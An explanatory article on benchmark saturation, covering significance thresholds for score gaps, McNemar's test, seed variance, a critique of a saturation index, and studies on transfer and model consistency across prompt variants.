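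A benchmark that meets only the first condition has stagnated. The five best models on LiveBench, a regularly updated collection of questions, are within 1.1 percentage points of each other, but they score only about 79%, so a better kind of model could still score much higher.

Saturation also differs from human-level performance. On AG News, models using word counts in 2015 already matched the official labels more often than non-experts did when they later relabelled the items, but the dataset still separated better models from worse ones for several years.

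High, nearly equal scores don't prove that the models have mastered the task. BERT's accuracy on IMDb reviews fell by almost ten percentage points when experts edited the reviews to reverse their opinions. Several models could have the same high score and share that weakness. Conversely, wrong labels can keep a model's score well below 100% even if it has mastered the task.

### The smallest gap that counts

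The standard error shows how large a gap must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If two models score around p on n test examples and their mistakes are independent, the smallest significant gap at the 95% level is

1.96 × √( 2p(1−p) / n )

| Dataset | Accuracy | Smallest significant gap | The same gap in test examples | True gap needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
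| AG News | 95.5% | 0.66 points | 50 | 0.94 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 96% | 0.54 points | 54 | 0.78 points |
| IMDb reviews | 96% | 0.34 points | 86 | 0.49 points |

The last column is needed because scores vary by chance in both directions. If one model's true lead on AG News is 0.66 points, the measured lead will be smaller than that about half the time, and the significance test will then not detect it. For an 80% chance of detecting a lead, the factor 1.96 has to rise to 2.80, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains. Finding "no significant difference" on a small test set is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good.

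Small tests also tend to exaggerate one model's lead over another. When the true lead is small, it reaches significance only in trials where luck enlarges it, and researchers are most likely to publish those trials. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that for several tasks in GLUE, most attempts to compare a new model with the best existing one had too few test examples to detect a difference reliably.

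By these thresholds, CARP's 0.72-point lead on AG News is just large enough to count, but SAM's 0.15-point improvement on the CIFAR-100 record is too small. XLNet's 1.4-point lead over ULMFiT on the IMDb reviews is far too large to be chance.

The thresholds also assume a single comparison, while a leaderboard allows many. Five models form ten pairs. If the models were equally good and the ten tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one pair differed "significantly". *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such tests, re-analysed a public comparison of several models. After correcting for the number of comparisons, it found that a third of the gaps between adjacently ranked models were not significant.

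### Comparing models item by item

Since good models share many mistakes, Miller recommends comparing their results on each question instead of their overall scores, which can reveal smaller gaps. For answers that are either right or wrong, the standard method is McNemar's test. It ignores every example on which both models are right or both are wrong. If b is the number that only model A gets right and c the number that only model B gets right, the difference is significant when

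|b − c| > 1.96 × √(b + c)

Suppose two models each make about 342 mistakes on the 7,600 AG News test items, an accuracy of 95.5%. If the mistakes were independent, the models would share only about 15 of them, and exactly one model would be right on about 653 items. One model would then need a lead of about 50 items to separate them, the same as in the table. If they share 240 mistakes, exactly one is right on 204 items, and a lead of 28 items, or 0.37 percentage points, is enough.

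How often two models disagree can matter more than the gap between their scores. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, some pairs of systems disagreed on only 2.5% to 7.5% of the questions. A 3.0-point gain there was better evidence of improvement than a 3.5-point gain between systems that disagreed more often in a test with the same number of questions.

An error bar beside each model's overall accuracy can't replace this test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the uncertainty depends on which two models are compared, so no single error bar per model is right for every comparison.

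### Variation between training runs

McNemar's test compares two trained networks, but papers usually compare two methods, whose scores also depend on the random seed. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds. Accuracies around 90.5% were as common as those around 91.0%, so the difference between two ordinary seeds could by itself produce a half-point lead.

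*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found pairs of CIFAR-10 runs whose scores differed by more than one point, even after long training. To test whether a lucky seed produces a better network, it split the test set into two halves of 5,000 photographs, because a better network should do well on both. The paper concludes that nearly all the variation is noise from the limited size of the test set. Different seeds change which photographs a network gets right, but hardly change how well it would do on new ones. Choosing the best of many seeds therefore raises the published score with little or no improvement in the classifier.

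Averaging several runs reduces this noise. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 example, scores varied by 0.14 points from run to run, so two single runs could easily differ by 0.39 points by chance. Averaging five runs of each method would reduce that difference to 0.17 points.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turn their definition into a number between 0 and 1, using the scores of the best model (s₁) and the fifth best (s₅):

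S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √( [s₁(1−s₁) + s₅(1−s₅)] / √n )

R is the gap between the two models' scores, measured in standard errors. If the scores are equal, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows, S quickly approaches 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

The ordinary formula divides by n, the number of test examples, but Akhtar and colleagues divided by √n instead. The 60 benchmarks they studied range from a few dozen examples to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest ones to look unsaturated merely because of their size.

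For AG News, this discount treats 7,600 items as if there were only 87. Suppose the best model scores 95.7% and the fifth best 95.2%. With the discount, the standard error is 3.16 points, R is 0.5/3.16 = 0.16 and S is 0.98, which is very high. With all 7,600 items, the standard error is 0.34 points, R is 1.48 and S is 0.11, which counts as low.

Some of the published examples change just as much. The last column of this table repeats the calculation with the full number of questions:

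| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | S, published | S, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

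The discount hardly changes the order of these five, but it does change their category labels. Akhtar and colleagues found the same across all 60 benchmarks. The rankings with and without the discount had a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. They conclude that the index is stable because most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring category. That is reasonable for comparing benchmarks with each other, but much less reassuring for anyone who wants to know whether a particular benchmark can still separate two models.

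The full-size version can also give a low index when the gap between models is not significant. In the AG News example, the gap is 1.48 standard errors, which is not significant by the usual test, but the index is only 0.11. The index reaches 0.7 only when the gap is smaller than 0.6 standard errors. On AG News, the five best models would have to be within 0.2 points of each other at full size, or within 1.9 points with the discount.

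The standard error should arguably be larger than the ordinary formula gives, because leaderboards often combine results from different prompts and settings, and a longer test does not remove the variation these cause. But nothing suggests that this extra variation matches the square root of n, so it would be better to estimate it from repeated runs.

The index also measures only the first half of the definition. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so the top models are always close to it. LiveBench therefore gets 0.99 at an accuracy of 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe as stagnation.

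### Saturation in 60 text benchmarks

With the discount, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Using the full test sizes would shrink every standard error, so it could only lower these counts.

High saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, affecting 54.5% of those more than five years old compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years, but this trend was not statistically significant. Age was one of the two most consistent factors in a model that considered many properties together, although 60 benchmarks is a small sample for separating the effects of so many properties.

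Test size was the other consistent factor, and larger tests were less saturated. This partly follows from the formula, because even with the discount, a larger test has a smaller standard error and so a lower S for the same gap. The finding still supports the advice to make tests larger.

Keeping the test questions private gave no visible protection against saturation, but only four of the benchmarks were private. If two of the four were saturated, the 50% share would have a standard error of 25 points, so even a large benefit could have gone unnoticed. Private questions can still prevent contamination, but they can't separate models once they all score well.

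Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Saturation did not clearly differ between benchmarks where models chose from a list of answers and those where they wrote their own.

Neither IMDb reviews nor AG News is among the 60 benchmarks, and CIFAR-100 was ineligible because the study covered only text. The most similar benchmarks on the list are GLUE, which includes a task using sentences from film reviews, and SIB-200, which tests topic classification in more than 200 languages. Akhtar and colleagues drew mainly on the benchmarks that large AI companies report for new language models, and these companies now seldom report results on the older classification datasets.

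### Plateaus that ended

A flat record does not always mean that a benchmark has reached its limit. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, used data from Papers with Code on 3,765 benchmarks. They took 1,079 curves of record scores from 654 of these benchmarks and grouped them by shape:

| Shape of the curve | Number of curves |
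|---|---|
| Fairly steady growth | 460 |
| Early growth, then a plateau | 378 |
| A long plateau, then a jump | 241 |

Scores on the IMDb reviews still had room to rise after a period of small gains. The best score rose only from 91.2% to 92.6% between 2012 and 2014, which might have suggested that the task was nearly exhausted, but ULMFiT reached 95.4% in 2018.

Ott and colleagues distinguish plateaus at a real ceiling from those that occur because methods have stopped improving or researchers have lost interest. The record score alone can't show what caused a plateau. On AG News, researchers have probably stopped improving the record partly because they lost interest in it.

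In a 2022 study using data from Papers with Code, researchers gave the two CIFAR datasets as an example of one benchmark levelling off after another. CIFAR-10 approached its ceiling first, and they judged that CIFAR-100 had not quite done so. However, some plateaus in the data may simply be missing entries, because the researchers estimated from a check of 20 datasets that Papers with Code had captured only about a third of the papers with record results.

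### Whether gains carry over to other tasks

If a benchmark's scores are still rising, the next question is whether the improvement carries over to other tasks. Models that did better on the original CIFAR-10 test set also did better on new test photographs, but those photographs covered the same ten classes, and other tasks are a harder test.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, took 19 network designs from 2012 to 2022, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%. They fine-tuned each on six datasets that specialists had collected for practical purposes, and searched for good settings for every network. Over the whole range, better ImageNet models tended to do better on these tasks too. Among networks above 70% on ImageNet, most of the benefit disappeared:

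| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain for 10 more points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 1.1 points |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 points |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 points |
| Skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.5 points |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.2 points |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 points |

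The tasks use different measures, which Fang and colleagues put on a scale from 0 to 100.

A ceiling explains the result for satellite images, where every network above 60% on ImageNet scored more than 98.5%, but not the result for eye disease. The best contest entry for eye disease scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with doctors, while Fang and colleagues' improved ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890. There was still room to improve, but using a network with a better ImageNet score did not raise the score. Stronger changes to the colours and shapes of the training images raised it by about 0.03.

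The same procedure gave a strong correlation on CIFAR-10. Fang and colleagues suggest this is because CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both consist of photographs from the web, while microscopes and camera traps produce different kinds of pictures. CIFAR-100's images also came from search engines, so improvements on it are probably a better guide to performance on other web photographs than on medical images. The claim about CIFAR-100 is an inference, because the study based its predictions on ImageNet scores, not CIFAR-100 scores.

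Pretraining on more varied pictures helped in some cases, and a large CLIP model beat the other networks on four of the six practical datasets. For every dataset except satellite images, ImageNet accuracy combined with a model's average score on the other five predicted its performance better than ImageNet accuracy alone.

In a newer study, *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found that language models have progressed unevenly across tasks. They gave 18 models questions that are easy for people and measured how often each model answered every question in a related group correctly every time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 8.0 points lower on groups with pictures than on text-only groups. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 45.5 points lower, so reliability with text is a poor guide to reliability with pictures.

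### Success or hidden unreliability

Researchers disagree about whether saturation is desirable. Akhtar and colleagues think it is if the benchmark is a valid test of a clearly defined task, because the models can then do what the benchmark's creators wanted. The benchmark is no longer useful for ranking those models, but they may be ready for practical use on the task.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, make a stronger case, using the IMDb reviews as one of their examples. They tested nine openly available language models on 100 examples from each of six datasets. Each example came in 24 versions, with changes that should not affect the answer, such as reworded instructions, different sample answers or random characters in the prompt.

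On the IMDb reviews, the models' accuracy was between 95% and 97%, and they gave the same answer to all 24 versions for 81% to 94% of the reviews. They were much more consistent than they would have been if they had made mistakes independently in each version. In that case, a model with 95.5% accuracy would be right on every version for only 33% of the reviews (0.955²⁴), and the most accurate model in the test would be right on every version for 54%.

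Across all six datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models become reliable on a task as they master it, and that researchers may not need to work on consistency separately.

The same figures can support the opposite view. A trivial change to the prompt altered the answer on 6% to 19% of the reviews, although the error rate for any one version of the prompt was only about 3% to 5%. Different versions produced errors on different reviews. With 100 reviews, these percentages are uncertain by several points.

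Models with nearly equal accuracy can also differ in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss model were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that changes that preserve a question's meaning can lower performance on widely used benchmarks by up to about 21%.

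*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* traces the problem to how researchers retire benchmarks. Once scores reach 90% to 95%, people attribute the remaining mistakes to bad labels and move on, so developers have little reason to fix the models' real mistakes. The paper corrected or removed faulty questions in samples from 15 such benchmarks. For most of them, bad questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. But on most of the corrected sets, no model from the start of 2025 answered every question correctly. In one question that several models got wrong, someone without a spoon stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it" got full of ink. The models had to say whether "it" was the pen or the coffee.

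Kelly and colleagues built their test to expose this kind of unreliability. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in a group require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. The score for a group is the product of these chances for its four questions. If a model gets 23 of its 24 answers right, an accuracy of 95.8%, three questions have a chance of 1 and the fourth has a chance of C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, so the group scores 33%.

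The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. The drop would be larger if mistakes occurred at random, because a model that is right 97% of the time would then get 16 answers in a row right in only 61% of cases. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

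Stricter scoring can also separate models that a simple average cannot. GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon were 2.2 points apart on single tries, a gap just too small to be significant if the two scores are treated as independent. On the group measure, they scored 92.4% and 80.5%, a gap of 11.9 points. The uncertainty also grew, but by less than the gap, so the difference became significant.

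These results do not show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final groups correctly, less than the leading models, even though the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three of four people solved. Misreading pictures caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, a difficulty that does not arise with film reviews or news items.

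How much reliability matters depends on the use. A film company that wants to know what share of 10,000 reviews is favourable can tolerate a 4% error rate if about as many reviews are wrongly labelled favourable as unfavourable. A program that replies to each unhappy reviewer cannot rely on errors cancelling out, and would need to be tested for how often the same review gets a different label.
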